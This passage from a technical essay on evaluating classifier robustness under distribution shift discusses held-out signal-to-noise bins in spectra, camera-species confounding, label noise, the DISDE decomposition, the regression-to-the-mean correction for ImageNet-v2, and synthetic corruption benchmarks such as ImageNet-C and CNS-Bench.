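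This was a sliced evaluation, so the classifiers could learn which classes are common among very noisy spectra and use that, as the reference model did with its lower threshold. In a held-out-bin evaluation, a classifier trained only on spectra with an S/N above 5 would have no such examples to learn from, so the rise below 5 might shrink or disappear.

The objects within a class can change with S/N too. Distant galaxies tend to be fainter, and the expansion of the universe shifts their spectral lines to longer wavelengths. A bin of weak galaxy spectra may therefore contain lines at wavelengths where the strong spectra rarely have them. Reweighting by class doesn't remove this difference, but a researcher who knows the distances can choose strong and weak spectra matched in both class and distance.

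### Cameras that see few species

In iWildCam, the wildlife photographs in *WILDS*, the recorded attribute is the camera that took each picture. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, counted how many of the 182 animal classes each of the 323 cameras had photographed. Half the cameras had fewer than five, and none had more than 24. Knowing the camera therefore greatly narrows the possible answers. A network can use the background of a familiar camera as a clue to the species, but not when the camera is new.

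Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random, which balances the groups only on average. With a handful of species per camera, groups of 32 or 48 cameras can still differ considerably. Irie and colleagues reprint baseline results that include two sets of unseen cameras. Macro F1, which the table gives out of 100, combines precision and recall for each species and then counts all species equally.

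| Set | Accuracy, familiar cameras | Accuracy, unseen cameras | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 82.5 | 62.7 | 48.8 | 37.4 |
| Test | 75.7 | 71.6 | 47.0 | 31.0 |

On new cameras, accuracy falls by 20 points on the validation set and only 4 on the test set, while macro F1 falls by 11 points on the validation set and 16 on the test set. Both sets involve the same kind of shift, so the reversal probably reflects which species lived in front of which cameras. Someone who saw only the test accuracies would have concluded that the network handles new cameras well.

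Irie and colleagues warn that the link between cameras and species may also be a problem for training methods that group examples by camera, because these groups differ in species as well as background. They leave open whether this explains why these methods have not consistently beaten ordinary training.

### Labels of uneven quality

An accuracy is only as good as the labels used to compute it, and labels made from weak signals are less reliable. Suppose there are two classes, the model is right about the true class with probability a, and the label is wrong with probability e, independently of the model's errors. Then:

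measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model that is right 92% of the time scores 90.3% in a bin where 2% of the labels are wrong and 75.2% in a bin where 20% are. Its score can therefore drop by 15 points from one bin to the other even though it performs equally well in both.

Errors in labels and predictions are often correlated. Software assigns the SDSS labels by comparing each spectrum with templates, so the same noise could cause both the software and the classifier to produce the same wrong label. That prediction would count as correct, and the measured accuracy would be too high. One remedy is to label weak spectra using a second, longer observation of the same objects.

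A reference model separates only some label problems from a failure to generalise. Random errors in the test labels lower its score too, so they count towards the difficulty gap. But systematic errors can raise its score. If the labelling software tends to label doubtful objects as galaxies, a reference model trained on weak spectra will learn to do the same. The model trained without weak spectra will not have learned this, so part of the transfer gap will come from its disagreement with wrong labels.

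Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, avoided splitting on some attributes for a related reason. They used CT scans of 901 lung nodules to test whether software can distinguish unfamiliar images from images that are ambiguous even to people. Four raters had each outlined every nodule and described it by nine features. Kahl and colleagues did not split on subtlety, because some raters may miss a faint nodule entirely, or on margin, because raters may draw a blurred edge in different places. They also ruled out internal structure, which would have left only one nodule in the held-out group.

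For the other six features they sorted the nodules by majority vote, discarded ties, and kept every patient who had even one nodule of the held-out kind out of the training set. They scored the network by the Dice coefficient, which compares the predicted region with the outline of one randomly chosen rater:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (predicted volume + outlined volume)

Holding out non-solid nodules lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.61. Holding out nodules by calcification, roundness, lobes or spikes lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.05. The main experiments used the two features with the largest drops, texture and malignancy.

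Leaving out subtlety and margin may not have been enough. Non-solid nodules look like a faint haze on a scan, so raters probably disagree about their edges too, which would lower the best Dice score a network can reach. Comparing the raters' outlines with each other, separately for solid and non-solid nodules, would show roughly how much of the 0.20 drop this disagreement explains.

Differences in nodule size could also change the score. If a network draws every outline 1 mm inside the true edge, its Dice score is 0.84 for a round nodule with a radius of 10 mm and 0.68 for one with a radius of 5 mm. The same edge error would therefore lower the score more in a bin with smaller nodules and less in a bin of malignant nodules, which tend to be larger.

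### Splitting a drop with a shared distribution

Reweighting by class corrects for one known difference between bins. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a more general method, DISDE, which estimates how much of a drop in performance comes from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in how labels relate to inputs. It requires labelled test examples, but far fewer than training a reference model would.

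DISDE compares errors on inputs that both datasets contain. Let e_train(x) be the model's average error on examples with input x from the training distribution, and e_test(x) its average error on examples with the same input from the test distribution. The method also uses a shared distribution, which is concentrated on inputs that are common in both:

p_shared(x) ∝ p_train(x) × p_test(x) / (p_train(x) + p_test(x))

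The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

familiar-input term = (average of e_train over the shared distribution) − (average of e_train over the training distribution)

label term = average of (e_test − e_train) over the shared distribution

new-input term = (average of e_test over the test distribution) − (average of e_test over the shared distribution)

The terms add up to the test error minus the training error, because the averages over the shared distribution cancel. The familiar-input term is large when the test set has more of the inputs on which the model already did badly in training. The label term is large when the same inputs have different labels in the test set than in training. The new-input term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

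A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart, like the one described earlier for measuring overlap, can provide the weights without anyone calculating the densities. It gives the probability c(x) that an input x comes from the test set. With equal numbers of examples from each set, each training-distribution example gets the weight c(x) and each test example gets 1 − c(x). Examples that the classifier cannot place with confidence keep a moderate weight whichever set they come from, and together they represent the shared distribution.

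Cai and colleagues tested the method on a drop in accuracy whose cause they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Without education in the data, two people with the same recorded attributes have different chances of employment in the two states, so the method should attribute most of the drop to the label term, and it did. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

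The table gives the terms for this and four other tests, in percentage points. The standard errors are below 1 point.

| Test | Familiar inputs | Labels | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, trained only on ages up to 25, tested on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, trained on too many people up to 25, tested on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
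| Land use from satellites, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Land use from satellites, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The second row is close to a held-out-bin evaluation on age, and it shows that the new-input term is not a transfer gap. The model trained on young people scored 66% on the whole population, and one trained on more people of all ages scored 73%, so the missing data account for at least 7 of the 17 points. They might account for 14, since Cai and colleagues reached 80% on the general population by reweighting the training data in the third test. At least some of the remainder is probably due to a difference in difficulty, since most people under 25 are still in school, which makes their employment easier to predict.

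The last two rows show that the result also depends on how the inputs are described. For the satellite images, Cai and colleagues replaced the pixels with the features each network had extracted. DANN, a training method that makes the features of old and new images hard to tell apart, nearly eliminated the familiar-input term and reduced the new-input term. But the label term grew by about as much, and the network was no more accurate on the new images. A large label term can therefore mean that the features have lost relevant information, even if the labelling never changed.

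The method also works with other variables in place of x, including the label. With the label, the familiar-input and new-input terms measure the effect of class mix, and the label term measures changes in accuracy within the classes. In the example with 95% and 70% accuracy, the shared distribution contains 58% class A, and the terms are 5.4, 0 and 7.1 points. The label term is correctly 0, because the model did no worse on either class. Metadata such as the instrument or the hospital can also replace x, as long as both bins contain examples from the same instruments or hospitals.

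### When the inputs reveal their bin

The age test worked because the general population includes people under 25. If Cai and colleagues had tested only on people over 25, the training and test data would have shared no inputs, because age is one of the inputs. They state that the decomposition is invalid without shared inputs, and holding out a bin usually leaves none.

A spectrum reveals its bin almost as plainly as a census record reveals a person's age. The software function specutils' *snr_derived* estimates S/N from the spectrum alone, by a method called DER_SNR. It divides the median brightness by this estimate of the noise, where Fᵢ is the brightness at pixel i:

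noise = 0.605 × median of |2Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₂ − Fᵢ₊₂|

The object's smooth light largely cancels in this difference, but the noise does not. The estimate assumes that the noise is normally distributed and uncorrelated between pixels two apart.

Suppose that 50,000 spectra are spread evenly over S/N from 0 to 50, with a cut at 20, and that a trained classifier can estimate S/N to within about 1%, as in the earlier example. It could confuse the two sides of the cut only for the roughly 400 spectra with S/N between about 19.8 and 20.2. These would make up nearly all of the shared distribution. DISDE could then detect a change in labels only right at the cut-off, where one would least expect it, and would attribute the rest of the drop to the inputs. A good split should leave a gap between the training and test ranges, which would remove those 400 spectra as well.

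Recording more about each example makes this worse. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare treated and untreated patients. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains that adding variables makes it more plausible that a comparison accounts for every relevant difference, but also brings the variables closer to perfectly predicting who was treated. A spectrum with thousands of brightness values is an extreme case.

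Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift can take any value when the supports differ, because nothing determines what the training labels would have been for inputs absent from the training data. Their alternative pairs inputs from the two datasets to keep the total distance between partners small, with a penalty that keeps the pairing spread out, and averages the difference between the partners' label distributions. This measure has a unique value even when the datasets share no inputs. But partners are only similar, and a weak spectrum is more ambiguous than its strong partner, so the measure could indicate a concept shift even if every label were correct. It also gives an upper limit on the test error rather than dividing the observed drop into causes.

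A measure that relies on shared inputs can miss a change in the labels without any sign that it has. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) introduces one such measure, called CJSD. When only the inputs moved apart, CJSD stayed within 0.002 of zero, while a competing score rose from 0.051 to 0.346 as the separation doubled, wrongly suggesting that the labels had changed. However, the largest value CJSD can take shrinks as the inputs become easier to tell apart, and reaches zero when they are completely separate. It would therefore be zero for two bins of spectra with a gap between them, whether or not the labels had changed.

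Replacing a spectrum with a few features that do not depend on noise would restore some overlap. The label term would then include every effect of the noise that those features do not capture, much as it included the effect of education in Maryland. The method can still test the third premise one variable at a time, with class or instrument in place of the spectrum, but it cannot replace a reference model on such data, whichever features are used.

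### Finding the variable responsible

For tabular data, newer methods can search for the variable behind a drop in performance. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) first split the drop into input and outcome terms, as DISDE does. They then score each variable by how well a shift in that variable alone would explain the pattern of losses across different kinds of people. Each score has a confidence interval, which matters when the test set is small.

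Their hospital example selects test patients by a recorded diagnosis. A model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days was right for 70% of patients in general and 53% of those with heart failure. Nearly every variable had a different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did not help identify the cause. The method attributed most of the drop to the inputs, mainly two diagnoses related to drugs and substance use. Clinicians at the hospital found this credible, because over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

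In a second example, accuracy at predicting who has public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. Here accuracy fell mainly because the relation between inputs and outcome changed, and annual income contributed most. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because the cost of living differs between the two states.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, point out that an average can hide a large loss in one group. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than the user will tolerate, then tests which variables could account for the loss. On similar insurance data from the same two states, accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall but by 19.4 in a subgroup containing half of the people in Louisiana. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. The earlier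 method could not have done this because it treated age, sex and race as background variables and did not score them individually.

Both methods use ratios of how common an input is in the two datasets, so they too need the datasets to overlap. SHIFT flags a variable when the data fail to rule it out as an explanation, so a small dataset can leave many variables flagged. Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT mainly for tabular data. They applied its first stage to text, but explaining a drop in performance on images or text requires someone to define meaningful features first.

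The explanation can be as mundane as a difference in data preparation. In Singh and colleagues' second example, a readmission model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and 15.4 points in a subgroup of about two-fifths of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits as a possible cause of both the input shift and the outcome shift. They then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a significant loss from the change in inputs.

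## Errors in the recorded attribute

The wrongly extracted count of emergency visits in the last example was an input to the model. The same kind of error in the attribute used for sorting puts examples in the wrong bin. The fourth premise of the argument for "not robust" is that the attribute is accurate enough to sort by. Random errors can make this premise false even if they average to zero over the whole dataset, because sorting groups together examples whose errors are in the same direction.

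### Regression to the mean

An extreme recorded value is more often a moderate value that error has pushed outwards than a still more extreme value that error has pulled back, simply because moderate values are more common. The examples in an extreme bin are therefore less extreme, on average, than their records suggest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the errors are normal with standard deviation ε, then:

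expected true value = μ + r × (recorded value − μ), where r = τ² / (τ² + ε²)

Suppose the true S/N of the spectra in a survey has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8, and the recorded S/N has an error of 4. Then r is 0.8, and spectra with a recorded S/N of 10 have a true S/N of 13 on average. In a second survey with a mean of 15 and the same standard deviation, spectra with a recorded S/N of 10 have a true S/N of 11 on average. A researcher who matched the two surveys on recorded S/N would be comparing spectra of different quality.

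Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. The recorded flips can't distinguish these coins from the rigged ones, but another ten flips of each coin would.

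### A new test set matched to an old one

Their real example is ImageNet-v2, which depends on the same kind of sorting, although it is not a held-out bin. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers would do as well on new pictures as on the ImageNet validation set, which researchers had used for years to compare models. They collected 208,145 candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation pictures. Then they showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that belonged to a given class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. At least ten workers saw each picture, and every grid included some validation pictures, so the same workers provided selection frequencies for both old and new pictures.

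For each class, Recht and colleagues sorted the old pictures into five bins by selection frequency, each 0.2 wide. They then drew ten new pictures in the same proportions and removed wrong or duplicate ones by hand. The average selection frequency was 0.73 in the new set and 0.71 in the old one, so the new pictures should, if anything, have been slightly easier. Yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models. The best model on the old pictures dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

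Recht and colleagues also drew two easier sets from the same candidates, one of pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 and one of the ten pictures with the highest frequency in each class.

| New test set | Average recorded frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

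"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that the models could not generalise to slightly harder pictures. But its table also hints that the recorded selection frequencies of the old and new pictures were not comparable. By interpolation, the new pictures would need an average frequency of about 0.90 to be as easy for the models as old pictures with an average of 0.71. This is only a hint, because sets with the same average can differ in spread.

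### Why the match failed

The old pictures had already passed a check when ImageNet was built, whereas the Flickr candidates included many poor ones. If seven of ten workers selected a picture, its true selection frequency is therefore more likely to be below 0.7 if it is a candidate than if it is an old picture. Engstrom and colleagues show this effect in a simplified model. The candidates' true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has mean α/(α + β), and those of the old pictures follow Beta(α + 1, β). If k of n workers select a candidate, its expected true frequency is (k + α)/(n + α + β).

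With α = β = 2, a candidate with seven votes out of ten has an expected true frequency of 9/14, or 0.64. For an old picture with seven votes, it is 10/15, or 0.67. The correction can also raise the frequency. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that when an old picture gets a low frequency in a new measurement, that frequency is probably too low. In the simplified model, an old picture with two votes out of ten has an expected true frequency of 0.33.

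To make the recorded frequencies match, the designer accepts candidates in proportion to how much more common their vote count is among the old pictures. In this model that ratio is proportional to k + α. A picture with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α. Perfect measurement would make it proportional to s alone. The extra α lets in candidates regardless of their quality, and the new set becomes a mixture:

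new set = w × Beta(α + 1, β) + (1 − w) × Beta(α, β), where w = n / (n + α + β)

The first part is the intended distribution and the second is the unfiltered candidate pool. For α = β = 2, their means are 0.6 and 0.5.

| Workers per picture | Weight on the intended distribution | True mean of the new set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.571 |
| 40 | 40/44 = 0.91 | 0.591 |

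The recorded mean is 0.6 in every row, because the designer chose the pictures to make it so.

### Measuring again

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture in ImageNet-v2 and a sample of the old pictures. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures, up from 71% originally, and 80.7% for the new ones, up from 73%. The new pictures therefore went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both averages probably rose because the second study paid better, admitted only workers with a good record and mixed more valid pictures into each grid. Workers couldn't tell old pictures from new, so these changes are unlikely to have favoured one set.

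They also found signs of the bias in the original votes:

- When they used only five workers per picture for the matching instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from about 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise in the votes contributes to it.
- When they matched on five votes and kept the others aside, the new set had an average frequency of 0.71 by the votes used for matching and 0.69 by the others. For the old pictures, both averages were 0.71.
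- When they first used separate votes to remove the worst candidates, the matched set had almost the same recorded frequency as before, but accuracy on it was about 3 points higher. With a perfect match, removing those candidates should have made no difference.

To find out how much of the drop this explains, they estimated what accuracy would be if ImageNet-v2 had the same true frequencies as the old set:

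adjusted accuracy = Σₛ (accuracy on new pictures with true frequency s) × (share of old pictures with true frequency s)

The true frequencies are unknown, so three estimates were tried. Treating the frequencies from the 40 votes as exact reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, which estimates bias from how much the result changes when one worker's votes are left out, reduced it to 4.6. The third estimate modelled each picture's true frequency as a draw from a mixture of beta distributions, with its votes varying around that frequency by chance. This left a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points out of the original 11.7 ± 1.0. Most of the correction comes from collecting better votes, and about 2 points come from modelling the remaining error.

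The original votes are less clear about the size of the correction. If accuracy depends on the true frequency as in the simplified model, the gap after matching with n workers should be:

gap = R + G × c / (n + c)

Here c is α + β, R is the gap that perfect matching would leave, and G is the part it would remove. With the new votes, the gap was 11.7 points without matching, 8.5 with five workers and 7.3 with ten. These three figures give an R of 4.7, and the formula predicts 5.6 points for 40 workers, close to the measured 5.7. With the original votes, the corresponding gaps were 20.8, 14.0 and 12.2 points, which give an R of about 9. Engstrom and colleagues consider a final gap of about 4 points plausible, because the adjustments were about twice as large as with the new votes and they expect the total correction to be larger too. They also say that ten workers are too few for a reliable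 extrapolation, a limitation that applies equally to the estimate of 9.

Some errors in the original votes may not average out, even with more workers. Every worker saw the pictures in a grid in the same order, so a picture in a spot that people tend to overlook could have lost votes from many of them, lowering its frequency.

### Disagreement about what the correction means

Later papers have repeated the 3.6-point figure without disputing it, including *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). The disagreement is about whether the figure counts as evidence in the models' favor.

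Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested five people, all co-authors, on 1,000 pictures from each set. The five had trained on other ImageNet pictures and could consult a guide to the classes. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the picture's valid labels. Each person's accuracy differed by less than 1 point between the two sets, while the models lost 5 to 8 points under the same scoring. Shankar and colleagues conclude that robustness to small shifts is a real problem for neural networks.

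With 1,000 pictures per set, chance can shift the difference between a person's scores on the two sets by about two points either way, so a small drop is possible but unlikely to be as large as the models' drop. Three of the five people had helped to label the test pictures more than six months earlier, but the two who had not did equally well on both sets.

This result is compatible with the correction. Selection frequency measures how often paid workers pick a picture out of a grid of 48, whereas the trained participants typically spent 26 seconds on a single picture. A worker may therefore miss a small or partly hidden object that a participant would notice. So the new pictures can have lower true selection frequencies, and be harder for models, without being much harder for a careful person. The human scores do show that the new pictures contain enough information to be classified as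 well as the old ones. The models may fall short because they trained on too few such pictures, but none of the three teams compared them with a reference model trained on pictures selected like those in ImageNet-v2, so the transfer gap is unknown.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the drop to the scoring. Many pictures show several objects, but the usual score accepts only one label. When they compared each picture's valid labels with an equal number of top guesses from each of 315 models, the gap between the sets was much smaller. They cite an estimate, from 1,000 pictures of each set, that 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new ones have more than one valid label. That difference alone can explain at most 4.4 points of the drop, even if models got every such picture wrong and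 every other picture right. The scoring can explain more only if models are marked wrong more often on the new multi-label pictures than on the old ones.

The two explanations may overlap, so their shares of the drop cannot simply be added. But *From ImageNet to Image Classification* notes that a picture with several objects can have a high selection frequency and still be hard for a model, so scoring could account for part of the 3.6 points that selection frequency leaves unexplained. Engstrom and colleagues mention two more possible sources. The first is that some workers are more willing than others to accept almost any picture. The second is that workers in two studies several years apart had to accept the old pictures, while only the later group had to accept the new ones.

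### Noise that affects both the sorting and the prediction

In a held-out-bin evaluation, errors in the attribute also put some of the examples meant to be withheld into the training set. Suppose 50,000 spectra are spread evenly over true S/N from 0 to 50, the recorded values have an error of 3, and spectra recorded below 20 are withheld. About 1,200 spectra with a true S/N below 20 will be recorded above it. They make up 4% of the training set, which is enough for a classifier to learn something about weak spectra. The test bin will contain about as many spectra with a true S/N above 20. Both effects make the accuracy drop smaller.

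An attribute estimated from the input itself can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example with one feature, the label is +1 or −1 and the classifier sees it with added noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for every example, so the true signal-to-noise ratio is the same throughout and accuracy is 84.1%. A researcher who doesn't know this takes the size of the feature as a measure of signal strength, and puts all examples with a value between −0.5 and 0.5 in the weak bin. Accuracy is then:

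weak bin: 15.0% / (15.0% + 9.2%) = 62%

strong bin: 69.1% / (69.1% + 6.7%) = 91%

In each line, the first percentage is the share of all examples that are in the bin and classified correctly, and the last is the share that are in the bin and misclassified. Accuracy differs by 29 points between the bins, although every example has the same signal strength. The weak bin contains the examples in which noise happened to cancel the signal, and the classifier tends to get those wrong. A reference model would do no better on them, so the whole difference would count as a difficulty gap. If the researcher sorted by a second, independent observation of the same objects, accuracy would be 84.1% in both bins.

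Random error in the attribute matters little for whole spectra like those of Barton and colleagues, because an S/N estimated from thousands of brightness values has little of it. It matters more when the attribute is the strength of a single spectral line or a difficulty score based on the errors of a few models. If five models all misclassify a picture, some of that is bad luck, so a sixth model of the same quality will do better on such pictures than their score suggests. Kordi and colleagues used the answers of thousands of language models, so their difficulty scores had much less random error.

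### One score for several kinds of degradation

A score can be free of random error and still describe the examples poorly. For instance, a spectrum with a high median S/N can have a noisy stretch. If the lines that identify the object are in that stretch, the spectrum is effectively weak for classification, even though it is in the strong bin.

Selection frequency combines even more factors, since a picture may score low because it is blurred, because the object is small or because the class name is ambiguous. Workers in Recht and colleagues' study often confused the class "nail", meaning the fastener, with fingernails. The score does not show which cause applies, and Recht and colleagues could not say what made the less often selected pictures harder for models. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports that classes with higher selection frequencies were generally easier for a standard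 network too, but that some classes deviated a good deal from this pattern.

Two bins or sources can have the same true score but different kinds of degradation. If blur accounts for most low scores in one source and ambiguous names account for most in the other, a model that handles blur well but ambiguous names poorly will seem robust on the first and not on the second. Where possible, designers should record the score's components separately, such as the noise in the blue and red halves of a spectrum, and hold out one at a time.

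### Reducing the error

The most direct remedy is to measure each example more times. In the simplified model with α = β = 2, the true mean of the new set falls short of the intended 0.6 by 0.4/(n + 4), so getting within 0.01 requires 36 workers per picture. Repetition only averages out errors that vary from one measurement to the next. It doesn't correct a miscalibrated instrument, and it would have reduced errors caused by the order of the pictures only if that order had varied between workers.

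A second remedy is to sort by one measurement and describe the bins with another. The average of the second measurement is free of the selection effect as long as its errors are independent of those in the first. Engstrom and colleagues kept some votes aside for this purpose, and those votes showed that the match had failed. But splitting the votes leaves fewer for sorting, which makes the match worse. For astronomical objects observed twice, a researcher can sort by the S/N of the first spectrum and give the classifier the second. The S/N of the second then shows how weak the test spectra really are.

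The third is to model the error. The simplest version replaces each recorded value with its expected true value, using the formula for regression to the mean and the distribution of the example's source. This corrects the average of a bin, but expected values vary less than true ones, so two sources matched on them can still differ in the spread of their true values. Modelling the whole distribution, as Engstrom and colleagues did, avoids this problem but requires more assumptions.

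Both versions require an estimate of the error size. For votes, the number of workers gives a rough estimate. For a quantity such as S/N, measuring a few hundred examples twice is enough, because the variance of the difference between two independent readings is 2ε², where ε² is the error variance of one reading.

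## Comparison with synthetic shifts

When an experimenter adds the noise, nobody has to estimate how much of it there is. A synthetic shift of this kind starts from examples that the model has not trained on, such as the strong spectra reserved for testing. The experimenter adds noise to bring each spectrum down to an S/N of 20, then 10, then 5, keeps the original label, and runs the same classifier on every version. If the signal is scaled to 1, a spectrum with an S/N of S₁ already contains noise of 1/S₁. Independent errors add up as squares, so lowering the S/N to S₂ takes:

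added noise = √(1/S₂² − 1/S₁²)

Lowering a spectrum's S/N from 40 to 10 requires adding noise equal to 0.097 times the signal. Errors in the original S/N have little effect on the result. If the spectrum recorded at 40 has a true S/N of 35, the degraded version has an S/N of 9.9 instead of 10.

### What the pairing secures

Every version shows the same objects, so the class proportions, distances and instruments cannot change with the strength of the noise. The third premise of the argument for "not robust" therefore holds, and the fourth holds because the exact strength is known.

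Comparing two versions of the same example also gives more detail. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, separate harmful flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, from corrections, where a wrong answer becomes right:

accuracy drop = share of harmful flips − share of corrections

A drop in accuracy from 92% to 90% could mean that the noise made 3% of the predictions wrong and corrected 1%, or that it made 9% wrong and corrected 7%. In the second case, the noise changes whether the classifier is right on about a sixth of the spectra, although accuracy falls by only two points. A binned test cannot count these changes because each object is in only one bin.

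Pairing can also reduce the random error. If 3% of predictions on 1,000 spectra change from right to wrong and 1% change from wrong to right, the drop in accuracy has a standard error of 0.6 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 spectra and the same accuracies, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and each set would need to be about four times as large to match the paired test. The advantage nearly disappears if 9% of predictions change from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right.

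Controlling the noise precisely does not also support the second premise, that the test examples are no harder in themselves. Anyone with a strong spectrum could add noise before classifying it, so the attainable accuracy is never higher on the noisy copies than on the originals, and is usually lower. In the earlier example with one feature, doubling the noise lowered accuracy by 15 points, although no other rule would have done better.

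It is much easier to measure, though, because a reference model can train on degraded copies of spectra that already have labels. The first premise requires the shift to be new to the original model, which depends on how that model was trained. Many image classifiers train on pictures that software has blurred, recoloured or made noisy.

### ImageNet-C

The best-known synthetic test set for image recognition is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation pictures, each at five levels of severity:

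- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, and supply four others for tuning. Their control over the changes is good but not perfect. For instance, they stored all the pictures as JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise is also slightly compressed.

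Fog hides more of a picture than a change in brightness does, so errors on the two are not directly comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(model, s) is the error rate at severity s, then for each type of corruption:

corruption error = Σₛ E(model, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s)

relative corruption error = Σₛ [E(model, s) − E(model, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

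Relative corruption error measures how much a model's error rate rises when pictures are corrupted, while corruption error measures its total errors on the corrupted pictures. The two can rank models differently. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean pictures, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, its corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's, but its relative corruption error was 105.0% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on corrupted pictures, but its error rate rose slightly more because of the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two networks.

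Dividing by AlexNet's errors does not remove the effect of difficulty the way a reference model would. AlexNet was not trained on the corrupted pictures either, so its errors include its own failures to generalise. If its error on fog is unusually high, dividing by that error will make every other network look good on fog.

### Generated pictures with adjustable snow

Adding noise to a finished picture is easy, but adding convincing snow is not. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator instead. For each combination of an object class and a shift, they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. Multiplying the adjustments by a scale s strengthens or weakens the effect:

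adjusted weights = original weights + s × adjustments

The first quarter of the generation process fixes the layout of the picture, so the benchmark applies its adjustments only after that. A dog in light snow and the same dog in heavy snow therefore stay in roughly the same position. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, of which eight are styles such as cartoons or tattoos and six are weather or airborne dust. Strong adjustments sometimes replaced the object altogether. In a hand-labelled sample, an automatic filter caught 88% of such pictures but also removed 12% of the good ones.

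Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that accuracy fell differently for different shifts. With snow, failures built up gradually. With the cartoon style, most failures occurred at a scale of about 1.5. They suggest that classifiers may then predict "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, part of the drop in accuracy occurs because the images keep their original labels even when those no longer describe them best.

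The ranking of the models could also change with the scale. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) did better than the other architectures at low scales and worse at high ones. In the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same. A test at a single scale, or an average over all scales, would not have shown the reversal.

The scale can be set exactly in the generator, but it has no physical unit. A scale of 2 does not correspond to a particular depth of snow, and it may not be equally severe for snow and fog. Dünkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator's training data can cause other changes to appear along with the intended one, so they cannot always attribute a failure to the snow alone.

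Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather shifts with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by conditions such as snow, rain and fog. A network trained on ordinary OOD-CV photographs was right about 95% of the time on the generated pictures up to a scale of 1.5. Its accuracy began to fall at 2, but even at 3, the highest scale in this comparison, it was higher than on the real photographs. They attribute this gap to differences in image quality, size and noise among the real photographs. Those differences exist, but the generated weather may also be too mild, or may lack something that makes real fog hard to see through.

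### What simulations miss

Real noise usually has structure. *A novel stellar spectrum denoising method based on deep Bayesian modeling* (Kang, He and Zhang, 2021) describes several kinds in SDSS spectra: correlated errors at neighbouring wavelengths, bright lines from the night sky, and spikes from cosmic rays.

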